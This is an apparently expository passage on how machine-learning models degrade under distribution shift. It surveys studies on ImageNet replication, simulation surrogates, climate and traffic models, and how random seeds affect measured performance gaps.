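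A simple model can also be used to measure how much harder the test environment is. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test of image classifiers, scales errors so that AlexNet, an early neural network, scores 1. But the simple model may itself transfer badly. If Beucler and colleagues had used only their cold-trained linear regression, whose error rose from 288 to 759, they would have estimated that the warm world was 2.6 times as hard, when the true factor for networks was 2.1. Their estimate for failed transfer would then have been 4.8 instead of 6.0.

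If none of these is possible, engineers can still report $h$ and $s$ and compare models on the same test cases, but they can't say how much of the gap is due to the model.

### The ImageNet re-collection

The best-known dispute over difficulty concerns ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test set than on the original, but their ranking hardly changed.

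Both collections relied on online workers to confirm that each label fitted its image. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from one pool of candidates, each with a different rule for how many workers had to agree. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set under one rule, 3.2 points lower under another, and 2.1 points higher on the images with the most agreement. All the labels were correct, and Recht and colleagues concluded that the models struggled with slightly harder images.

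The 11.8-point drop came from the set that was meant to match the original in worker agreement. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the match was biased. They compare the problem to having one pile of coins that always land heads and another of fair coins. If each coin is flipped ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time and seem to belong in the first pile, though more flips would show the difference. Similarly, some of the new images had received high agreement by luck. When 40 workers rated each image afresh, average agreement was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, they could not explain about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop. Engineers who match test cases by a noisy rating of difficulty should therefore check the match with fresh ratings.

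Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, offer another explanation. Many photographs show several objects, but the usual scoring method counts only one label as correct. When they accepted any valid label, the drops across 315 models shrank from roughly 6–14 points to 0–11, and 78 models lost less than one point. By their count, 48% of the new images have several valid labels, against 16% of the original ones. However, those labels came from two separate annotation projects, and in an earlier sample of 1,000 images from each set, the shares were much closer, at 34% and 30%. The two explanations may also overlap, so it would be wrong to add their effects.

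Because the models' old and new accuracies lay close to a straight line, researchers began to use the line itself as a baseline. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines *effective robustness* as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{test}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{train}}(f)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the accuracy in the test environment that ordinary models with the same held-out accuracy would reach. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted, a model with 80% on the original images should get about 68.6% on the new ones. If it gets 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points. CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text, became known for high values.

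Effective robustness compares a model with other models, so measuring it requires many models and a clear trend across them, which is sometimes missing. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports no strong correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy on the worst-served group when the link between a case's source and its label changed. The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) followed image models through training and found that the ratio of shifted to held-out accuracy rose steadily (a correlation of +0.978 with training progress), while robustness measured against a fitted line fell (−0.56 to −0.85). Shifted accuracy was improving, but more slowly than held-out accuracy would predict.

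### How the choice of score changes the verdict

So far, an error has been a wrong answer or a squared distance. Many predictors output a graded score instead, and a person or program acts when the score passes a threshold. Such a predictor can fail in several ways, and each measure detects only some of them.

Suppose the parcel classifier gives the probability that a delivery failed, and the engineers raise an alarm when that probability is 0.5 or higher. They test it on five successful deliveries and five failed ones. In a darker simulator, every probability rises by 0.2.

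| | Scores for real deliveries | Scores for failures |
|---|---|---|
| First simulator | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.65, 0.65, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Darker simulator | 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.75 | 0.65, 0.85, 0.85, 0.95, 0.95 |

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen delivery. One of the 25 pairs of a failure and a delivery is in the wrong order, so AUROC is 0.96. Adding 0.2 to every score doesn't change their order, so AUROC is still 0.96 in the darker simulator.

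The alarms change a good deal:

| Measure | First simulator | Darker simulator |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False alarms among real deliveries | 20% | 40% |
| Missed failures | 20% | 0% |
| Average stated probability of failure | 46% | 66% |
| Actual share of failures | 50% | 50% |

Accuracy stays at 80% only because the classifier misses one fewer failure, which offsets the extra false alarm. If nine runs in ten were real deliveries, the same error rates would give 80% accuracy in the first simulator and 64% in the darker one. Calibration has worsened too, since the classifier now overstates the chance of failure by 16 points on average.

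This problem, *threshold drift*, is relatively easy to fix. Raising the threshold to 0.7 restores the original rates of false alarms and missed failures, although the engineers need some labelled cases from the darker simulator to find the new value. A fall in AUROC is more serious, because changing the threshold can't correct the ranking of the cases.

The right measure depends on how people use the scores. A reward model that picks the best of several answers to one question must rank those answers correctly, but adding a constant to all their scores does no harm. For a judge that blocks any answer below a fixed score, that score must correspond to the same answer quality in both environments. If people read the judge's scores as probabilities, the scores must also be well calibrated.

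Language models are often scored by *perplexity*, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. It depends on both accuracy and confidence, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. On a yes-or-no task, a model that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident has a perplexity of 1.65, while one that is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident has a worse perplexity of 2.01.

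Moving to a new environment can make this conflict much more common. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, trained a model to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, like those in training, copies with lower perplexity were nearly always more accurate (correlation −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities, so choosing a copy by its perplexity on these strings would have meant rejecting the best one.

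Some scores also depend on a model's overall accuracy, which makes models hard to compare. One example is the area under a curve that shows the error rate on the cases a model answers as it declines more of those it is least sure of. An accurate model scores well even if its confidence is uninformative. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), which tests ways of predicting image classifiers' mistakes under shift, therefore uses a corrected version as its main score. The correction subtracts the area the same model would have if its confidence perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

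## How much predictors have degraded between simulators

The effect of moving a trained network to a new range of simulator settings has ranged from no harm to a 35-fold increase in error. Both extremes come from the same network design on two different factory processes, so an engineer cannot rely on a single figure to predict the effect. The largest experiments cover factory processes and climate. Two smaller ones, on driving and radar images, test predictors on real data.

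### Four industrial processes

Engineers may want to simulate thousands of designs for a motor or heat sink, which is slow and expensive. A *neural surrogate* is a network that approximates the simulator's results in much less time. Setinek and colleagues tested surrogates on designs outside their training range for four processes: rolling hot metal slabs, forming sheet metal, spinning a motor's rotor at bursting speed, and cooling electronics with a finned heat sink.

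For each process, experts named the setting that most affects the result. The researchers trained surrogates on one part of that setting's range and tested them on a separate part. They defined easy, medium and hard versions of each split and reported mainly on the medium one.

The table shows each surrogate's error in the training range, then in the test range, averaged over four seeds. The error is a root mean squared error that combines outputs such as temperature and stress on a common scale. GraphSAGE passes information between neighbouring points of the simulated object. PointNet gives each point a summary of the whole object, and Transolver uses attention to relate distant points.

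| Process | Proxy A-distance | GraphSAGE | PointNet | Transolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 1.765 | 0.025 → 0.262 (10×) | 0.035 → 0.305 (8.7×) | 0.027 → 0.940 (35×) |
| Sheet forming | 0.929 | 0.080 → 0.181 (2.3×) | 0.105 → 0.152 (1.4×) | 0.067 → 0.072 (1.1×) |
| Motor | 0.314 | 0.234 → 0.308 (1.3×) | 0.188 → 0.267 (1.4×) | 0.059 → 0.057 (1.0×) |
| Heat sink | 1.767 | not tested | 0.428 → 0.490 (1.1×) | 0.225 → 0.560 (2.5×) |

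Transolver's temperature error on rolled slabs rose from 1.2 to 21 K, and its deformation error rose from 0.5 to 9 mm. For comparison, the root mean squared error of Beucler and colleagues' raw-input climate network rose by a factor of about 3.5 in the warm world.

Shift distance is only a rough guide to these losses. On hot rolling, PointNet's error and the shift distance were both larger for the medium and hard splits than for the easy one. The relationship is weaker across processes. Hot rolling and heat sinks have almost the same distance, yet Transolver's error rose by a factor of 35 on hot rolling and 2.5 on heat sinks. This is partly because Transolver's starting error was much lower on hot rolling, but its error also rose more there in absolute terms, by 0.91 compared with 0.34. PointNet degraded more on motors than on heat sinks, although the distance for motors is less than a fifth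 as large.

Held-out error in the training range would not have identified the best surrogate for the test range either. On hot rolling, GraphSAGE and Transolver have almost the same error in the training range, but Transolver's error is 3.6 times GraphSAGE's in the test range. On heat sinks, PointNet has the highest error in the training range and the lowest in the test range. Transolver's results on other processes would also have been a misleading guide to hot rolling, since it is the most accurate of the three surrogates on sheet forming and motors in both ranges.

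Setinek and colleagues did not report reference models trained in the test ranges, so these factors combine failed transfer with any change in difficulty. Transolver's small degradation on sheet forming may therefore understate its failure to transfer. Its stress error fell from 4.0 to 3.4 MPa in the test range and its deformation error halved, which suggests that some outputs were easier to predict there.

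### What adaptation recovered

An engineer usually knows the settings of a new design before simulating it. *Unsupervised domain adaptation* uses those settings during training, without needing the simulated results. Each surrogate first converts a design's settings into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and uses that list to make its prediction. Adaptation penalises differences between the representations of the two ranges:

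$$L = L_{\text{train}} + \lambda\, d\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{train}}$ is the error on the training cases, $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$ are the representations of settings from the training and test ranges, $d$ measures how much these representations differ, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Setinek and colleagues tried four versions of $d$ with many values of $\lambda$, in 1,508 training runs.

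The errors for individual outputs are a safer guide to the benefit of adaptation than the average errors, which appear to use different formulas for adapted and unadapted networks. GraphSAGE's average error on hot rolling fell from 0.262 to 0.199 with adaptation. In one comparison on heat sinks, Transolver's average error fell by 25%, but its temperature error only went from 14.14 to 14.10 K and its velocity and pressure errors were practically unchanged.

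Adaptation reduced most of those errors modestly. On hot rolling, the best adapted version of GraphSAGE had errors 3% to 14% lower than the unadapted version, depending on the output. Transolver's stress error on the same process fell from 29 to 23 MPa, still 15 times its error in the training range. Its temperature error rose slightly. On motors, adaptation cut stress errors by 2% to 5%.

Adaptation also worsened some of the results that engineers care about. On heat sinks, the relative error in temperature along a line through the air rose from 2.4% to 3.0% for PointNet and from 1.5% to 1.9% for Transolver, in the versions with the best average error. On sheet forming, the relative error in stress along the sheet's centre line roughly quadrupled, from 0.03 to 0.13 for Transolver and from 0.17 to 0.71 for GraphSAGE. The sheet-forming result is harder to interpret because the unadapted Transolver's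 error is much higher in the training range (about 13.5) than in the test range (0.03). This may be because the measure divides by stresses close to zero.

Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult without the correct answers for the test range. With one version of the penalty, choosing $\lambda$ using the true test results could have cut GraphSAGE's temperature error on hot rolling from 3.9 to 3.5 K. A rule that did not use those results chose values that raised the error to 45 K. The rule estimates test error by giving more weight to training cases that resemble test cases, but there may be few such cases when the training and test ranges do not overlap. Setinek and colleagues conclude that the method for choosing $\lambda$ arguably matters as much as the adaptation itself.

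The penalty may also remove information that the surrogate needs. The ranges differ in the setting that most affects the result, and penalizing the surrogate for distinguishing the ranges tends to make it ignore that setting.

### Climate models in another season

Beucler and colleagues compared simulated climates whose sea temperatures differed by the same amount everywhere, but real climate change warms some places more than others. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues wanted a more realistic shift that needed no new simulations, so they used the differences between seasons. They divided a ten-year simulation of a stable climate into four regions and four seasons, then trained networks to predict the effects of clouds, radiation and other small-scale processes.

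In each region, they trained seven kinds of network on one season at a time, with three seeds each, which gave 336 models in total. They then tested every model on the other three seasons, for 1,008 results. Five of the seven designs were the top entries in a public competition on the same data, so the results reflect some of the strongest models available for this task.

They plotted the logarithm of each model's relative error against the energy distance between the two seasons. A perfectly robust model would give a flat line. A hypothetical slope of 0.2 would mean each extra unit of distance multiplies the relative error by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22.

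Relative error tended to rise with distance in every region, for every kind of network and for every group of physical processes. The correlation between distance and the logarithm of relative error ranged from 0.21 for models trained on September to November to 0.57 for the northern mid-latitudes, so distance explained at most a third of the variation within any of these groups. These correlations measure how closely the results follow a line, so they cannot show which network lost the most accuracy.

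Some of the exceptions have a physical explanation. Radiation models trained on December to February did better on spring than on autumn, although spring was further from the training data in energy distance. One of the two radiation outputs is the heat the atmosphere radiates down to the surface, which depends mainly on temperature and humidity. Early spring is still cold and dry, like winter, while autumn retains some of summer's warmth and moisture. The energy distance covered the whole state of the atmosphere, so differences with little effect on this output masked the similarity in temperature and humidity between winter and early spring.

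### From seasons to decades

A seasonal test is useful for climate change only if models that handle a change of season well also tend to handle climate change well. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues checked this using a reconstruction of past weather based on observations. They trained two versions of each of 200 designs for a small network that predicts monthly rainfall. They trained one version on one season and tested it on the opposite season, and trained the other on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025.

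In three of the four regions, designs with lower errors across seasons also had significantly lower errors across decades. In the fourth, the change between decades was too weak to separate good designs from bad ones. The researchers propose detecting such cases by comparing the ratio of test error to training error under both shifts. This requires labelled data from the changed climate, which does not yet exist for future climates.

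The result supports using the seasons to rank designs, at least for this one task. It does not show how to convert a loss between seasons into a loss under climate change. The warming expected this century could also take models much further from their training data than the past four decades did.

### Robust models that are less accurate

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also tested whether building physical knowledge into a model makes it more robust. They compared four models of radiation at the Earth's surface:

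- A physical model used textbook equations, with separate formulas for clear and cloudy skies and 38 adjustable numbers.
- A standard network had 8.4 million adjustable numbers and received all 12 inputs at once.
- A version of the network that won the competition had 7.6 million.
- A *compositional* network combined four smaller networks, for sunlight and for heat radiation under clear and cloudy skies. Each received only the inputs relevant to its part, and an estimate of cloudiness determined how to blend their predictions.

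The physical model's relative error rose least as the seasons grew further apart, but it was the least accurate model in its training season. The compositional network was more robust than the other two networks and, in the training season, much more accurate than the physical model. This pattern held for all four training seasons, with ten seeds each.

The standard network's performance fell more steeply than that of the more robust models, but it remained more accurate in every test season. It is therefore the better choice of radiation model for these seasons. The more robust models would be better only if a larger shift raised the standard network's error above theirs. This happened to Beucler and colleagues' raw-input network, which did worse than linear regression in the warm world.

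### Forecasting traffic

Researchers can make the same kind of split from recordings. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) uses about 45,000 real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Networks receive the first part of a scene and make six forecasts of where a vehicle will go. The researchers used three different methods to choose about 15% of the scenes to withhold for testing, and also made an ordinary random split.

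The table shows how much larger four networks' errors were on the withheld scenes than on unseen scenes like those in training. Endpoint error is the distance between the vehicle's true final position and the closest of the six forecasts. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a forecast path comes within 25 cm of another road user's actual path.

| Withheld scenes | Change in endpoint error | Change in collision rate |
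|---|---|---|
| Random | −1% to +1% | −7% to +4% |
| Most irrelevant road users, which the researchers then deleted | +21% to +27% | −39% to +12% |
| Highest risk for the vehicle | +8% to +21% | +21% to +45% |
| Unusual road layouts, mostly long and straight | +8% to +37% | −9% to 0% |

These losses are much smaller than those on hot rolling, but endpoint error alone understates the danger. On average, the risky scenes raised endpoint error less than the other two shifts did, but raised the collision rate the most.

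Navarro and colleagues combine the results into two scores. For each measure of error, they divide a reference error by the network's error, once for the familiar scenes and once for the withheld ones. They take the geometric mean of the two ratios and average it over all measures:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sqrt{\frac{r_m^{\text{seen}}}{e_m^{\text{seen}}}\times\frac{r_m^{\text{unseen}}}{e_m^{\text{unseen}}}}$$

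Here $M$ is the number of measures, $e_m$ is the network's error on measure $m$, and $r_m$ is the reference error. For the *quality* score, the reference is a simple network that gets no information about the road or other traffic. For the *stability* score, it is a network of the same design trained and tested on the random split. Scores above 1 mean the network did better than its reference.

| Network | Quality | Stability |
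|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Simple baseline | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The simple baseline is the most stable and the least accurate overall. AutoBot is the least stable, but it has the lowest collision rate on all three sets of withheld scenes, so stability alone would be a poor basis for choosing a network.

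The stability score can also hide a loss of accuracy. Wayformer's endpoint error was 2.11 m on the less risky scenes and 2.36 m on the risky ones, a rise of 11%. On the random split, the errors were 2.31 m and 2.33 m. Dividing the random-split errors by the first pair gives ratios of 1.09 for the familiar scenes and 0.99 for the withheld ones. Their geometric mean is 1.04, which looks like an improvement. Removing the risky scenes from training and validation made the familiar scenes easier, and this gain outweighed the loss on the risky ones. The ratio for the withheld scenes is also imperfect, because the random-split error was measured on different scenes that may have been easier.

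Navarro and colleagues attribute all the differences to the shift, but they trained each network only once per split, so small differences could be due to chance.

### Radar classifiers trained on simulated images

Real radar images are expensive to collect, so developers sometimes train classifiers on simulated ones. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with ten classes of target in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained on 806 simulated images, which other researchers had carefully matched to real ones, and used fifty random starting points for each setting.

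The classifiers trained on unaltered simulated images were between 11% and 26% accurate on real images, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Adding strong random noise to the training images raised this to between 73% and 92%. The noise had a standard deviation of 1.2 on a pixel scale of −1 to 1, so the noisy images looked little like either the original simulated images or the real ones. Rainey and colleagues suggest that the noise made the classifiers less sensitive to backgrounds and individual pixels.

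The 73% to 92% result is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the noise level using the same real images, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. The simulated images must have contained most of the information needed to recognise the real targets, and the classifiers trained without noise did not use it.

Rainey and colleagues then tested whether a classifier is least accurate on the images that differ most from its training images. They flagged an image as an outlier if its internal representation was unusually far from that of the nearest noisy training image. In four of the classifiers trained with noise, this test flagged 48% to 92% of the noise-free simulated images but 16% to 32% of the real ones. The classifiers were nevertheless more accurate on the simulated images. On real images taken from a much steeper angle, the classifier with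 the most flagged images was also the most accurate of the four.

### Where little was lost

In most cases with small losses, training had covered the kind of outputs that the test required. The true outputs for motors, for example, were so similar in the two ranges that the classifier used to calculate their proxy A-distance was wrong about 42% of the time, close to guessing. In the driving study, the random split produced almost no loss because its test scenes came from the same mix as its training scenes.

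Coverage also explains some relative errors below 1. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found that models trained on autumn data (September to November) sometimes predicted changes in summer cloud (June to August) better than models trained on summer data. The autumn data contained most of the summer values, along with more extreme ones.

Some other models that degraded little were inaccurate to begin with. PointNet's error on heat sinks rose by only 14%, but it was already almost twice Transolver's in the training range. On the unusual road layouts, the simple driving baseline's endpoint error fell by 5%, to 7.7 m, compared with 2.9 m for Wayformer.

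Even with good coverage, some networks degrade more than others. On motors, GraphSAGE's error rose by 32% and PointNet's by 42%, while Transolver's did not rise, although all three were trained on the same simulations.

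## Telling a real drop from run-to-run variation

Navarro and colleagues trained each driving network only once per split, so a repeat of their experiment could rank some of the networks differently. Chance affects any measured gap because engineers test on a limited number of cases, train with particular seeds, and try only a few of the environments in which people might use the model. Testing on more cases would not show how the next training run will turn out.

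### Noise from a finite test set

The *standard deviation* of a set of results is roughly their typical distance from the average, and the *variance* is its square. If a model errs on a share $p$ of all possible cases, its error rate on $n$ randomly drawn cases has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The parcel classifier's 29% error rate on 1,000 cases from the second simulator has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a gap of 25 points is far too large to come from an unlucky draw of cases.

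Comparing training runs is harder. Suppose the engineers train many classifiers with different seeds and test them all on the same 1,000 cases. The scores will differ even if the classifiers are equally good, because each one happens to miss different borderline cases. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, derived a way to subtract this noise:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\operatorname{Var}_h\big(\text{err}_S(h)\big) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Var}_h\big(\text{err}_i(h)\big)\right)$$

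Here $\text{err}_S(h)$ is the error rate of model $h$ on the test set, $\text{err}_i(h)$ is 1 if the model gets case $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and $\operatorname{Var}_h$ is the variance across training runs. The first term is the observed variance of the test-set error rates. The second is the variance they would have if mistakes on different cases were independent and each case were missed as often as it is across the runs. The difference estimates the variance in the models' true error rates. It is large when a model that misses one case is more likely to miss others.

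Suppose every run is right on 900 of the 1,000 cases, and half of the runs are wrong on each of the other 100. If each run's result on those 100 cases were an independent coin flip, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across runs. If the observed standard deviation is 0.5, there is no sign that any run is better than another. If it is 1.3, the standard deviation of the runs' true accuracy is about $\sqrt{1.3^2-0.5^2}=1.2$ points, and some runs really are better.

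Jordan trained 60,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. The networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the best exceeded 95%. But when Jordan split the test images in half, the quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The standard deviation of the networks' measured accuracy was 0.149 points, while that of their true accuracy was an estimated 0.033 points.

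Jordan then trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and tested them on five sets of images.

| Test images | Estimated true standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test set | 0.034 points |
| The re-collected set by Recht and colleagues | 0.071 points |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 0.179 points |
| Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 0.181 points |
| Sketches | 0.257 points |

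The observed standard deviation on the ordinary test set was 0.118 points, and most of that variation was noise. The true standard deviation was 7.6 times as large on sketches as on the ordinary test set, or about a quarter of a point. That is too small to explain a drop of several points, but it can affect close comparisons. Jordan estimates that a group of 50 such networks will typically include two that differ by more than one point on sketches.

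Scores on most pairs of test sets were almost uncorrelated, so doing well on one kind of unfamiliar image did little to predict doing well on another. The main exception was the pair made up of sketches and artistic renditions. Both sets contain many sketch-like images, but scores on one still explained only 14% of the variation in scores on the other.

Training can also be unstable when the environment stays the same. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on a small classification task. The true standard deviation across runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Engineers therefore need to measure the spread in the training environment before they attribute any of the spread in a new environment to the shift.

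### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trace this kind of scatter to underspecification, in which the same training procedure can produce models that perform differently only outside the training environment. If the parcel and the open door both predict success in the first simulator, the seed may determine which cue the parcel classifier relies on, and held-out error will not show which one it is.

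D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection. They tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on heavily altered versions of them. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
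| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

With 50,000 test images, independent mistakes could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points. The copies of ResNet-50 therefore differ by more than noise on pixelated images, but their variation when brightness is altered is only slightly above what noise could produce. Pixelation separated the copies of ResNet-50 most, while contrast separated the copies of BiT most, so the amount of variation depends on both the alteration and the network.

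Some failures recur in every training run, unlike those caused by underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks help predict the diagnosis in the training images, so any model that minimises held-out error will tend to use them. Retraining would produce much the same model, so the average drop in performance would be large and would vary little between runs. An underspecified procedure could instead produce a good model on one run and a poor one on the next.

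Accuracy can vary more between training runs on a small test group simply because the group is small. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions and found that accuracy varied more between copies within some skin types than overall. To test whether small samples could explain this, they repeatedly shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and recomputed the variation. For three of the four skin types they examined, random groups of the same size often showed as much variation as the real group. For the fourth, with 798 images, only 3% of the shuffles produced as much variation, which hints at a real difference. This is weak evidence because they tested four groups, and they call the analysis exploratory.

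Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that, without further assumptions, held-out accuracy cannot identify the model that will do best in a new environment. Training many copies and keeping the one with the lowest held-out error does not solve this problem.

### Why WILDS found little extra scatter

Koh and colleagues took steps to reduce underspecification in WILDS, and they mostly found no extra variation between runs in the new environments. Leaving out two data sets, they report an average standard deviation between runs of 2.6% outside the training environment and 2.0% inside it. The standard deviations they list for the eight remaining data sets average 2.2% outside and 2.1% inside, so the difference may be smaller than reported. They suggest two possible reasons for the small difference. Each data set has several training environments, which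 may rule out some of the shortcuts that a single environment would allow. They also chose training settings using a separate set of shifted cases, which may have helped them avoid settings that produce erratic models.

The choice of comparison may explain part of the disagreement. For four of the eight data sets, the "inside" result comes from models trained on a mixture of both environments and tested in the new one. This accounts for the new environment's difficulty but does not show how much models vary in their training environment, which Jordan and D'Amour et al. measured. The figures also include finite-sample noise, and many rest on only a few runs. Two data sets, on tumours and on poverty, account for most of both averages.

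The excluded data sets do show a difference. On online comments, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 for accuracy on the worst-served group. Koh and colleagues excluded these data sets because smaller groups give more variable results. Smaller groups do have more finite-sample noise, but that doesn't show that noise accounts for the whole increase. Jordan's estimator could separate this noise from any other variation.

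The kind of shift probably also affects how much results vary between runs. Most new environments in WILDS are similar to the training environments, as one hospital is to another, but heavily pixelated pictures are unlike anything in ordinary ImageNet training. Jordan cites a 2024 analysis of a simple classifier by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, in which the result depended more on the starting weights when inputs fell outside the range of the training data.

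However, variation between runs can shrink again far outside the training range. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, alongside a related task with up to 32. Accuracy on addition was stable up to 16 digits. From 17 to 32 digits it varied greatly between seeds, and beyond 32 it was low. A small spread can therefore mean either that all the models succeed or that they all fail.

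### Language and speech models

Evidence is mixed on how much language models vary between training runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained models of five sizes with ten seeds each and found training largely stable, with some exceptions. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when only the starting weights changed. The same models varied relatively little on a test of commonsense sentence completion and in perplexity on Wikipedia text, so the amount of variation depends partly on the test.

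The sharpest contrast in run-to-run variation between old and new environments comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a model on 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings six times, each with a different random seed. The six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The model with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error on Common Voice.

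Harder recordings explain some of this. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.1% of the average error on easy audiobooks, 4.7% on difficult ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. Ginjala and colleagues attribute most of the increase on Common Voice to the change of environment. Every run started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the training data and *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Most of the spread remained when dropout was disabled.

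They also show that a larger test set can leave the variation between training runs almost unchanged. One of their measures is the error rate for the worst-served accent group divided by the rate for the best-served. Expanding the accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998 made the uncertainty range of this ratio nine times narrower for a single model, but the standard deviation between seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22. A paper that reported only the single-model range would appear very precise, even though retraining with a different seed could give a quite different ratio.

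Adding 500 hours of more difficult audiobooks made the training data more varied and reduced the effect of the seed on most measures. This fits the first explanation that Koh and colleagues give for WILDS. Quantity alone does not seem to be enough, because increasing the clear recordings from 100 to 460 hours increased the spread between seeds by 37%. A comparison that kept the number of recordings fixed suggested that variety was the cause, but with six seeds the result was not statistically significant.

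Variation between seeds can exceed the effects of a training method, even in studies that don't set out to measure a shift. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek. They spent weeks interpreting small differences between training sets before they repeated one recipe with three seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than any data or recipe effect they had measured, and about twice the 3.4-point sampling error for their 1,000 questions. All three models reasoned in Greek, so the seed affected accuracy but not the behaviour the training was meant to produce.

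To detect a true difference of $\Delta$ between two recipes, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate the number of seeds needed for each as

$$S \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. The two constants limit false alarms to 5% and missed differences to 10%. With $\sigma = 4.4$, a difference of 6.3 points requires about 11 seeds per recipe and one of 3.2 points about 40. They could not afford either.

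Even these numbers are rough, because three seeds give a poor estimate of $\sigma$. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the measured one. With six seeds, the range is still about 0.6 to 2.5 times.

To save compute on very large models, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score fluctuates over the last few saved copies of one training run, instead of training with several seeds. This can reveal an unstable score, but if the run has settled at 76, it can't show that another seed would have settled at 69.

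Learned evaluators also vary from run to run. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that performed alike on familiar data but disagreed in new conditions. Pairs from different pretraining seeds agreed less than pairs that shared one. Developers usually repeat only the final stage of training, which takes little compute, so they may underestimate how much their reward model's scores depend on chance.

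### False claims of superiority

Many papers compare one run of a new model with one run of an old one. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) cites published claims that one text classifier beats another by 0.008 to 0.017, with no mention of random seeds. On the three tasks it examined, results for this type of model could vary so much between seeds that they were "effectively unknown".

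Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the seed to a standard calculation for medical imaging. If $\text{SE}_{AB}$ is the uncertainty in the difference between models A and B due to finite test cases, and $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations between their seeds, the total uncertainty is

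$$\text{SE}_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{AB}^2+\delta_A^2+\delta_B^2}$$

If each model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of at least 1.4 points. Even with an unlimited test set, a one-point lead would leave about a 24% chance that the other method is better on average. Sanchez and colleagues find that with realistic test sets, a lead must exceed three points to be convincing.

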